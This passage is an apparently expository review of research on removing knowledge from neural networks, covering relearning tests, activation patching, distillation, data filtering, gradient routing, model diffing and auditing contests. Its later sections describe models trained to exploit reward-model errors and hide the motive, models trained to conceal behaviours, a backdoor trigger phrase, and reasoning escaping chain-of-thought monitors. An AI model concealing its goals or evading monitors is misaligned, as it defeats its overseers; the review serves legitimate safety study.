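
Retraining restored 90% of what RMU had removed, but only 18% of what the newest combination had removed. The newest combination also did almost no damage to general knowledge. The results for biology and for historical dates were similar, at 26.4% and 30.9% after retraining.

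This is a large improvement, and it shows that the 88% figure reflects the methods of 2024 rather than a general law about neural networks. But it is less clear that the facts are gone. The newer methods are designed to concentrate their changes on whatever is specific to each fact, so they might hide facts one at a time, and Deeb and Roger had warned that their test could miss knowledge hidden this way. Xiao and colleagues also focused on retraining, and they list jailbreaks and compressing the weights to lower precision as other ways the knowledge might return.

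### Putting back parts of the original model

Researchers can also look for the surviving knowledge inside the network, for example by copying pieces of the original model into the unlearned one and checking which ones restore the old answers.

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) examined what unlearning had changed inside two models with 7 billion weights each. They had trained each model to forget ten well-known concepts, in the same way that earlier researchers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. Their experiment relies on a common account of how models store facts, in which a neuron's output direction holds a piece of knowledge and its activation determines how much of that knowledge enters the residual stream. Unlearning could have changed the directions, the activations or the attention heads.

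For each possibility they restored the original version and calculated

1 − (distance from the original model's logits after the restoration) / (distance before it)

A score of 1 means that the model again responds like the original, and 0 that nothing has changed.

| What the researchers restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Output directions of the neurons | under 0.001 |
| Results of the attention heads | above 0.3 |
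| Activations of neurons in the last few layers | 0.8 or more |
| Activations and attention together | above 0.9 at best |

Restoring the output directions made no difference, presumably because unlearning had hardly altered them. The training had changed how the model retrieves its knowledge. Similarly, the earlier study of toxicity in GPT-2 found that training left the toxic neurons' directions intact but made the neurons less active. Hong and colleagues also found that answers to unrelated questions changed along with answers about the forgotten concepts, as expected if training had adjusted a general recall mechanism.

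Their high scores need careful interpretation, though, because activations from the original model's last layers already contain most of its answer. Copying them in supplies information that the unlearned model may no longer be able to compute. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the output directions survived, but weaker evidence that the unlearned model still has everything it needs to reach the answer by itself.

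The same doubt applies to *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve methods for making an image classifier forget one category, such as birds. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the features specific to that category, then moved those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model, with some amplification. For eight of the twelve methods, this raised accuracy on the forgotten category above 80% in both datasets. Several of these eight had left accuracy at zero, so they would have passed a test of the model's outputs.

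One of the eight methods was retraining without any pictures of the category, which is often regarded as the ideal form of unlearning. The retrained classifier's accuracy on birds went from 0% to more than 95%. But the retraining started from a model that had already seen a huge collection of general images, and Jang and colleagues attribute the result to features inherited from that model. The classifier had therefore already learned about birds. Language models carry the same risk, because leaving something out of the last stage of training doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining.

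Recovery was 0% for a method that resets some layers and retrains them, which Jang and colleagues count as deletion. However, after the reset, those layers were never trained to use bird features, so they might not have used them even if the earlier layers still produced them.

### How deep the forgetting goes

Lee, Kim and Jo avoid part of this problem by copying activations in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original, which can still decode them. If the original continues to give the forgotten answer, the activations must still contain it.

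They compare three models: the original, the unlearned model, and one trained without the forgotten material. First they replace a layer's activations in the original with those of the model that never saw the material, and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Then they do the same with activations from the unlearned model. For each layer,

share erased = (fall with the unlearned model's activations) / (fall with the never-taught model's activations)

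Lee, Kim and Jo limit the share of knowledge erased at each layer to between 0 and 1, then average it over the layers that carry the knowledge. In one example, the correct answer was "historical fiction". At a middle layer, the never-taught model's activations lowered its log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's by 0.30, so unlearning erased only 23% of the knowledge there. The average across layers was 0.21, while the score from the logit lens was 0.80. Lee, Kim and Jo think unlearning shifted the representation so that the lens could no longer read it, although the rest of the network could.

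They applied the measure to 150 unlearned versions of a model with a billion weights, made with eight methods. A score of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the material from those that had not. The best version from each method, judged by other criteria, scored between 0.25 and 0.87, and two of the eight scored above 0.77, so the measure doesn't find suppression in every case. A high score can also be misleading, because it doesn't distinguish thorough forgetting from damage that goes beyond it. The material consisted of invented biographies added by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such knowledge is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

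The depth also varied with the type of question. In a model trained to reply "I don't know", the average score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and every other type. The researchers suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes", so learning to say it changes deeper layers. It doesn't contradict a person's name in this way, and for those questions training changed only the output.

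In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how a model's activations can retain information that doesn't appear in its output. The last step of a language model computes the logits as Wr + b, where r is the final list of activations. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, which stay the same if the same amount is added to every logit. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. So if moving r along some direction v raises every logit equally, information stored along v doesn't affect the model's output.

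Let μ be the part of the activation along v that depends on the secret, τ² the variance of the random noise along v, and ε the most by which a step of length one along v changes any logit, apart from the common amount. Then

information about the secret in the activations ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

information about the secret in the output ≤ ε² × variance of μ

Here N measures how widely μ is spread, and equals its variance if μ follows a bell curve. If that variance is nine times the noise, the activations hold at least 1.7 bits of information, enough to narrow ten equally likely answers to about three. If ε is zero, the output holds no information, and further work on the output would not change what the activations contain.

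The theorem assumes bell-shaped noise that is independent of the prompt and the secret. It shows that this situation is possible, but not that unlearning produces it, so the researchers looked for it in real models. At each layer, they trained a decoder on 80% of the forgotten questions to produce the answers from the activations, then tested it on the rest. One question asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party of Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. Across invented biographies, news articles and hazardous biology, the activations generally revealed more of the forgotten information than the output did.

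RMU seemed more thorough than two rival unlearning methods on multiple-choice questions about biology, with 31% correct against about 42% for each rival. Simple linear probes also found little remaining knowledge. But decoders that could write free text recovered more hazardous content from RMU's activations than from those of its rivals.

Reisizadeh and colleagues then added the decoder to the training, so that the model learns to defeat it. This reduced the leak but didn't end it. On the news articles, the original model scored 63.7 for knowledge of the contents. Their model scored 40.1 after unlearning and 45.3 after retraining on a small part of the material, while a model unlearned with NPO alone rose from 41.3 to 50.1. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question instead of one, their model's leakage score was 80.6, compared with 96.4 for the original. Some of those answers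 may have been lucky guesses, and testing a model that had never been trained on the articles would have shown how many.

### Switching off French

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports a real experiment that closely resembles the French assistant example. Researchers switched off a single French feature in Gemma 3, and the model stopped producing French but still understood it. Its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning held up.

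The intervention changes activations but not weights, so there is no reason to expect it to delete anything. The result is informative because the intervention suppressed the model's writing in French with no apparent effect on its understanding of the language. A tester who only counted French replies would have reported that the model had lost its French. The study concludes that such interventions affect what a model is inclined to say, not what it knows. It also raises the possibility that fine-tuning works the same way, but the experiment doesn't test this.

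Facts seem harder to switch off than a language. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models by changing their biology features. Setting the features to zero was ineffective. They had to be set to negative values, and even then the models lost the answers to only some of the questions. A model normally uses one language for each reply, so something like a switch may control the language, whereas a fact about biology can depend on many features at once.

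### How many recovered answers are real

Deeb and Roger's relearning results, and those of later studies that used their design, come from multiple-choice tests. A model can pick the right option without being able to write a sensible answer. A 2026 re-examination of six versions of Llama 3 8B, each unlearned with a different method, suggests that multiple-choice scores overstate how much knowledge the models recover.

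Much of the knowledge came back, by the usual measure. The original model answered 73% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The version unlearned with RMU answered 28%, then 70% after further training on material unrelated to biology. Its general knowledge fell slightly during that training, so a broad improvement can't explain the gain. A broad improvement could explain the gain in another version, which had been badly damaged. The training repaired it, raising its general knowledge score from 25% to 55% along with its biology score.

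The re-examination also tested whether the models were merely refusing to answer. In one version, removing the internal direction that controls refusal cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but did not detectably raise the biology score. In that model at least, unlearning had done something other than teach it to refuse.

The researcher then had the models write out answers to questions they had started to get right after their activations were edited. The written reasoning supported only 40% of the new correct answers in one model and 47% in another. For the rest, the text contradicted the chosen option, failed to support it or made no sense. Two other versions wrote gibberish in response to every question, even though one of them had gained 30 points on the multiple-choice test.

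Much of the incoherence came from the damage that unlearning had done to the models' writing, so it does not show that more than half of the recovery was false. When the investigator made the same check on questions that these models had answered correctly both before and after the edit, the reasoning held up only 60% to 63% of the time. The samples were also small, and one person judged which answers counted as genuine.

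Even so, the correction can be large. In the invented example, retraining raised the score by 40 points. If only 45% of that gain were genuine, 18 points would remain, barely more than the comparison model's gain of 15. The comparison model's new answers would need the same check.

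## Can a capability or habit be removed or kept out?

Most unlearning methods leave knowledge in the weights, but that doesn't prove a network can't lose it. A model that was never trained on French has no French to recover and can still be good at English, so the kind of weights the company wants can exist. The company's problem is how to get them, either by changing its existing assistant or by training a new model.

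### Identical outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model loses an ability when it learns to match the outputs of one that never had it. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on both English and Korean text, until almost no difference remained. They also trained a network that started from random weights to do the same.

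All three models now behaved almost identically, but the formerly bilingual model learned Korean quickly, while the fresh network took about as long as the model that had never seen Korean. The researchers got the same result with models that could add and subtract but were supposed to have lost multiplication and division.

Many unlearning methods try to approximate the outputs of a model that never learned the unwanted material. Here the match was nearly perfect and the ability still came back fast, so a closer match would not have helped. The ability's return depended on the starting weights. This is good evidence that suppression results from the usual way of unlearning, in which developers take a network that already has the ability and adjust its outputs.

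### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of large models. Developers rarely have a model like the English-only one to copy, so Lee and colleagues made a teacher by suppressing Korean in the bilingual model with one of three existing unlearning methods. They then trained a student, starting from random weights, to match the teacher's outputs. The student learns only from those outputs, so it doesn't inherit whatever else the teacher's weights still contain.

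The students resisted retraining much better than their teachers did. In some cases they relearned Korean almost as slowly as the model trained only on English. But the results depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, unlearning with RMU left a teacher that got 62% of the wanted problems right and 6.8% of the unwanted ones. Another method, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on unwanted text, left a teacher that got 80% and 1.3% right. Distillation worked less well with the RMU teacher.

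Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried a partial version, which they call UNDO. It damages the suppressed network and then repairs it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random weights

α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets how much noise to add. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if both are 1, the result is a fresh network. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The researchers then train the damaged network to match the suppressed one, usually until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the wanted material. A larger α destroys more of the hidden structure but lengthens the repair. For Korean, resistance to retraining rose roughly in proportion to the computing power spent on repair. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only once α reached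 about 0.55.

At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. A company that has already trained its model would need this computing power on top of what the original run used, though the extra amount is much smaller if it was going to distil the model anyway.

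UNDO did less well on the WMDP questions about hazardous biology and cyber-security. It made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to retraining, but lowered the model's general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and some rival methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short. It used text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining data, compared with 20% to 35% in the other experiments. Hazardous biology may also overlap with ordinary biology far more than Korean does with English, which would make it harder to remove only the hazardous knowledge.

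The French assistant has the same difficulty. A student model trained to copy it would need to learn to read French, and would then probably learn to write French sooner than a model that had never seen any. Distillation can keep out of the student only what the copied behaviour doesn't require.

### Moving further from the original weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, also found that large changes to the weights help, this time in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object, then tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A network retrained without those pictures recognised just under half of them. Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same level. But when they trained it further on only the other pictures, its accuracy on the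 forgotten ones jumped to nearly 100%. The same further training hardly changed the retrained network's accuracy.

The methods that failed this test had moved the weights only a short distance, measured as

distance = √(sum of (new weight − old weight)² over all weights)

Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that move the weights further. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the remaining pictures. Another includes the distance moved in the training objective, so that training increases it. Both made networks much more resistant to relearning than earlier methods did, but the most resistant networks were also the least accurate on new pictures.

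Moving a model's weights far from where they started doesn't prove that an ability has been removed. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. CIR, which keeps its changes as specific as possible, also resisted retraining fairly well. Large changes probably help only when they destroy something that the unwanted ability depends on.

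### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning unwanted material by removing it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. A program first searched each document for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then examined the rest and removed those it classified as unsafe. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

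The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total. The filtered models scored at about chance on hazardous biology questions that came without answer choices. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

They then trained the models on documents about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when the unwanted subject comes up.

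This is the best evidence so far that a fairly large language model can lack a body of knowledge rather than have it suppressed. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can run several thousand more at little extra cost, but they think good training material would be harder to obtain. Even the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

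### Filtering words instead of documents

When a harmless document contains a few sentences on an unwanted subject, a filter that works on whole documents has to either keep those sentences or discard the entire document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology.

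The researchers identified medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder that Google had trained on Gemma 2 9B. They picked out about 600 dictionary entries with medical descriptions and marked a token as medical if at least two were strongly active on it. They also marked neighbouring tokens on which any of these entries was active, so that all of "insert the catheter" was marked and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder on the entire training set would have taken too much compute, so they used a sample of marked text to train a classifier that needs much less. The stricter version of the method replaces each medical token with a placeholder and gives the model no training signal for predicting it.

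Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. It scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and lost a little ability in biology and none in subjects further from medicine. Filtering whole documents instead gave a model equivalent to an unfiltered one trained with only about 30 times less computing power. Both factors grew with model size.

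A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject without understanding it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the one trained on data with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. They suggest that a model can easily learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. Filtered models were worse at telling medical fields apart, so a developer couldn't easily teach such a model to answer questions about neurology and refuse those about infectious disease.

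Filters also make mistakes. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They also note that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, but researchers could still get basic French out of it because some pages included a French phrase or sentence. A company that wanted to pretrain an assistant without French would have to filter out such fragments as well as French documents.

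A developer can make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, though this also removes more of what the model should learn. In Rathi and Radford's tests, aggressive filtering made models worse at everything, but larger models could learn much of the wanted material from the text that was left. Rathi and Radford suggest that larger models might also learn more from the fragments of unwanted text that a filter misses, and their models were too small to rule this out.

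### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that tolerates some unwanted text going unidentified. The method leaves unwanted material in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. Ordinarily, every training example can change every weight. The developer multiplies some of these changes by zero, so that an example on the unwanted subject affects only a reserved part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training.

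The method depends on what the researchers call absorption, in which material that nobody has labelled can also end up in the reserved part of the model. In one experiment, they trained a model so that, through most of its middle layers, the token "California" could affect only the weights that write to one chosen dimension of the residual stream. Afterwards, that dimension was also associated with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", although they had not routed those words. When Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests from a small model and labelled only some of them, routing worked better than filtering out the labelled stories.

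Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method in work that involved Anthropic. They call their version selective gradient masking. In one experiment they trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. The model treats text in one of three ways:

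- Text labelled as Spanish changes only the reserved weights.
- Text confidently labelled as English passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text, which may contain either language, can change any weight.

When training ends, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

In one test, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After the weights reserved for Spanish were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so in effect less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage seems to stay low because the reserved weights become good at Spanish early on, so further Spanish text mostly changes those weights, even without a label. Leakage fell as the models grew from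 8 million to 64 million weights.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained this model, and models made by other methods, on a mixture that included biology. The table shows how much biology text each needed to predict such text as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
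|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking matched the stricter filter but still let the model learn from articles on medicine and chemistry. Training was about 5% to 6% less efficient. One run gives the developer both a full version, which could go to trusted researchers, and a version with the reserved weights deleted. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text. A developer also has to choose the subject before training starts, so masking can't be used to find where an existing assistant's French is.

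### Training against a subject from the start

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out text and also trained the model against some of it. They removed the most medical fifth of their training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on the most medical of the removed documents. Such steps would soon ruin a finished model, but the ordinary steps in between kept repairing the damage.

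Glarou and Jaggi retrained the resulting models on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for their largest models, which had about a billion weights. The last two columns show how much worse each model was than the unfiltered one at predicting correct answers before retraining.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Extra loss, medical questions | Extra loss, biology questions |
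|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

DETER's model needed 20 times as much retraining as the one trained on filtered documents. In the smallest models, the advantage was only about 3 times. DETER's model lost slightly more biology knowledge than the one trained on filtered documents, but less than the models made with the other two methods.

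However, the absolute numbers are very low. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, far too little to teach a model medicine. If that was enough to bring the filtered model level with an unfiltered one, either the filter had left much of the medical knowledge in place or the measure mostly reflects the style and vocabulary of medical papers. The models' answers to medical questions are a better guide to what they know, and DETER's lead was smaller on those. By the end of a longer round of retraining, the model with filtered tokens answered about as badly as DETER's.

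These figures also can't be compared directly with those from other studies. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed at least 85 million tokens of retraining, and O'Brien and colleagues' resisted 300 million. The three groups used different subjects, measures and retraining settings, and Glarou and Jaggi picked whichever learning rate undid each method fastest. The ranking of methods is also unsettled. Undoing document filtering took at least six times as much retraining as undoing RMU in the Wikipedia experiment, but only 1.5 times as much in Rathi and Radford's largest models.

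DETER also shows a weakness in the relearning test. Its models learn medicine more slowly than models trained only on filtered text, so they easily meet the standard for removal. But the filtered text still contained some medicine, which the models could have learned before training suppressed it. Slow relearning may mean that the knowledge is absent, or that training has made it harder to recover. Glarou and Jaggi leave it to future work to find out how much medical knowledge remains.

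### Limiting what a model learns from bad examples

Filtering seems to work less well for habits than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works better for facts because facts are precise and come from a small share of documents. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a bad request, so it could pick up these habits almost anywhere in its training data.

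In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tried to control sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them against better judgement, while a model was learning it. They had three Qwen models answer the same 1,400 questions both sycophantically and independently, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that differed most between the two sets of answers. In the smallest model, adding this feature's direction made 88% of initially independent answers sycophantic.

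They then trained the models on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with ordinary instructions. During training, they added the feature to the activations wherever the model was predicting a reply:

h′ = h + βv

where v is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, and β is the strength. After training, they stopped adding it. In the largest model, this reduced sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary training on the same replies. Subtracting a modest amount of the feature during training had the opposite effect and left the models more sycophantic.

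Adding sycophancy during training leaves less of it afterwards, perhaps because training pushes less hard on the weights when the model already gives the intended reply, as in the refusal example. Suppose a model would give a sycophantic reply 10% of the time, and the added feature raises this to 90%. The push then falls to a ninth of its strength, because the feature already produces most of the sycophancy that the weights would otherwise have to learn. When the researchers remove the feature, much of the sycophancy goes with it. This calculation is a simplification, and Wang and colleagues describe their own similar explanation as a prediction that the results support but the mathematics does not guarantee. Anthropic found that asking a model to cheat during training stopped the cheating from spreading to other behaviour, which may have a related cause.

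The method limits how much of a habit a model picks up from bad examples. It did not always bring sycophancy below its level before training, so it isn't a way to remove a habit the model already had. Developers also need to know which habit to expect. At high strengths, adding a random feature reduced sycophancy in the largest model as much as adding the right one, so part of the effect may come from disturbing training in general. At low strengths, the right feature had a clearer effect than random ones.

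Wang and colleagues had hoped that less sycophantic models would also refuse more harmful requests. Refusals rose by only 2.1% relative to ordinary training in the largest model, and fell in the smallest. The benefit was larger when the request came with a sentence urging the model to comply. Sycophantic training had made the largest model much more likely to comply with these requests, and one version of the method recovered about 95% of the lost refusals. Reducing one habit doesn't guarantee that another will improve, even when the two seem closely related.

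### What a model can still find or work out

The hardest practical objection to all of these methods is that dangerous knowledge is mixed with useful knowledge. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Such a filter would do little harm to a model for writing poetry, while a model for medical researchers would lose material it needs. Filtered models did as well as others outside biology, but that finding doesn't rule out a loss within biology. A developer can solve part of this problem by keeping a full version for trusted users, but then has to protect that version and decide who can have it.

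Filtering the training data adds little to the cost of pretraining a new model, but it is extremely expensive for a company that discovers an unwanted ability afterwards, because the company would have to pretrain the model again. It could instead use distillation, which takes a large share of the original computing power, or newer unlearning methods, which take much less but have weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

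A model can use information it never learned if a user or a search tool supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and their filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining together with supplied passages. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

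A capable model might also infer what its developers left out, by combining permitted facts or reasoning from a few examples. Nobody has tested this properly, since the largest model in these filtering and masking studies had only 6.9 billion weights. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help, because a model inferring dangerous knowledge would reason at length in its chain of thought, where a monitor could catch it. That argument has weakened during 2026, as leading models have learned to solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning.

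These limits also affect what "removal" can mean. A model that had never seen French might still write passable French if a user put a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt, even though it doesn't know French by the relearning standard. The company could truthfully say it had kept French out of the weights, but not that its assistant would never write French.

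## Can inspection show that a behaviour is gone?

None of the tests so far can show the makers of the French assistant whether its French is gone. Even if it relearns French slowly, training may only have made the knowledge harder to recover. The makers would not need such indirect evidence if they could inspect the network and see that nothing in it can write French. Whether they can do this depends on how much of a network researchers can understand and on what it takes to prove that something is absent.

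### Presence is easier to prove than absence

The assistant's makers can prove that it is still able to speak French by finding just one working mechanism. If steering its activations produces fluent French, that is enough, even if they understand little of the rest of the network. Proving that the ability is gone would require an account of everything the network could do, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

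Behavioural tests can at least put a number on what remains possible. Suppose the makers ask 10,000 French questions and get no French answers. If the true rate of French answers is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^10,000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0003, so they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%. An assistant that receives a million such questions a day could still answer up to about 300 of them in French.

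The bound also holds only for questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. Gaperon-8B switches to French after a three-word Latin phrase. If a trigger is three words from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases, and 10,000 random guesses have a 1 in 100 million chance of including the right one.

Looking inside the network does not automatically remove this limit. Probes, dictionaries and written descriptions all depend on activations, which exist only while the network processes some text. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as faithful over a stated range of inputs if the intermediate values it predicts closely match the model's own on those inputs. Matching the outputs is not enough. This standard could distinguish the model that never learned Korean from the one trained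 to imitate it, although their outputs were almost identical. But an explanation that is faithful on ordinary conversations could still miss whatever the Latin phrase triggers.

The weights are the same for every input, so a proof based on them could in principle cover inputs nobody has tried. It would have to account for how the weights act together, which researchers can't yet do for a large model.

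Networks can also contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the same behaviour, which Méloux and colleagues call overdetermination. A company could therefore find one mechanism that lets its assistant produce French, destroy it, and confirm that it is gone, while a second mechanism still lets the assistant produce French.

### Comparing a model before and after training

The company can at least compare the model with a copy from before the training to see what changed, a method called model diffing. Post-training usually takes far less computing power than pretraining, so there should be less to explain than in a whole network.

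Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. They ran the same text through each model, recorded the activations at the middle layer, and trained the crosscoder to rebuild both:

base activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

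chat activations ≈ b′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

Each entry has a single strength f but two directions, d for the base model and d′ for the chat model. If only the chat model uses an entry, d should shrink to zero. The researchers scored each entry by

½ × [1 + (length of d′ − length of d) / (the longer of the two)]

A score near 1 marks an entry as chat-only, near 0 as base-only, and near ½ as shared.

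Most of the 3,176 entries that looked chat-only in the original version of the crosscoder were not. The sparsity penalty in that version grows with the length of both of an entry's directions, so training can shrink a small but real direction to zero. The crosscoder can also use other entries to rebuild the same concept in the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues detected both errors by checking how well each apparently chat-only entry helped to rebuild the base model's activations. A version that keeps only the strongest entries, instead of penalising length, largely avoided these errors. Its chat-only entries included one for false statements by the user, one for personal questions to the model, and several for different kinds of request that the model refuses.

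To test whether these entries matter, the researchers took the base model's activations, added the chat model's version of chosen entries, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions were from the unaltered chat model's. Using the whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start of a reply, but only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the part of the activations that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary did, so the dictionary missed much of what training had changed. The gap was more than three times as large near the start of a reply as over full replies, which fits the view that post-training acts mainly on the first few tokens.

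The study covered only middle layers and small models. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different situations. The entries that only the base model uses matter most for removal, but Minder and colleagues left these relatively unexplored. The flaw they found would presumably affect these entries too. If post-training had only weakened a French feature, the original crosscoder could shrink its direction in the assistant to zero, and the company would mistake suppression for removal.

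A simpler approach is to have a language model compare the two versions' replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that this was about as accurate as a method based on sparse autoencoders. But it can find only differences that appear in the replies, so it would miss French that never appears in one. In one experiment, it missed a model's hidden assumption about gender.

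Strictly, researchers should compare the assistant with a model that never learned French, which would come from a separate pretraining run. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to separately trained models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. When a feature seems to explain a difference in behaviour, the researchers check it by steering the model's activations. This check can't reveal a difference that the crosscoder has missed.

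### Contests with a planted secret

Researchers test auditing tools by giving a model a secret and asking investigators to find it. In the best-known contest, run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in 2025, the secret was a motive. In the version described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model is based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as one for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal the reason. The investigators had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

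Three of four human teams succeeded, but *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that teams could spend tens of researcher-hours without success. In earlier work on this task, success depended heavily on access to the model's training data, where teams could find the invented study.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to AI agents. Agents equipped with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the descriptions, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic. In a typical success, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The researchers had trained the autoencoder only on generic text, so its own training examples did not include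 the invented study. However, they started it from a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on text about the study.

The descriptions helped agents explain odd behaviour but did not help them find significantly more of it. Agents with search access to only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they tended to assume the problem came from post-training and looked there.

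More training doesn't always make the descriptions better for this purpose. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, and reveal that the model made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but extended training lowered some.

Testing tools on a single planted motive can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or giving only praise to Anthropic researchers, and was trained not to confess. An AI agent could chat with each model and use one extra tool before submitting ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The three best tools each used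 a helper model to write many varied prompts.

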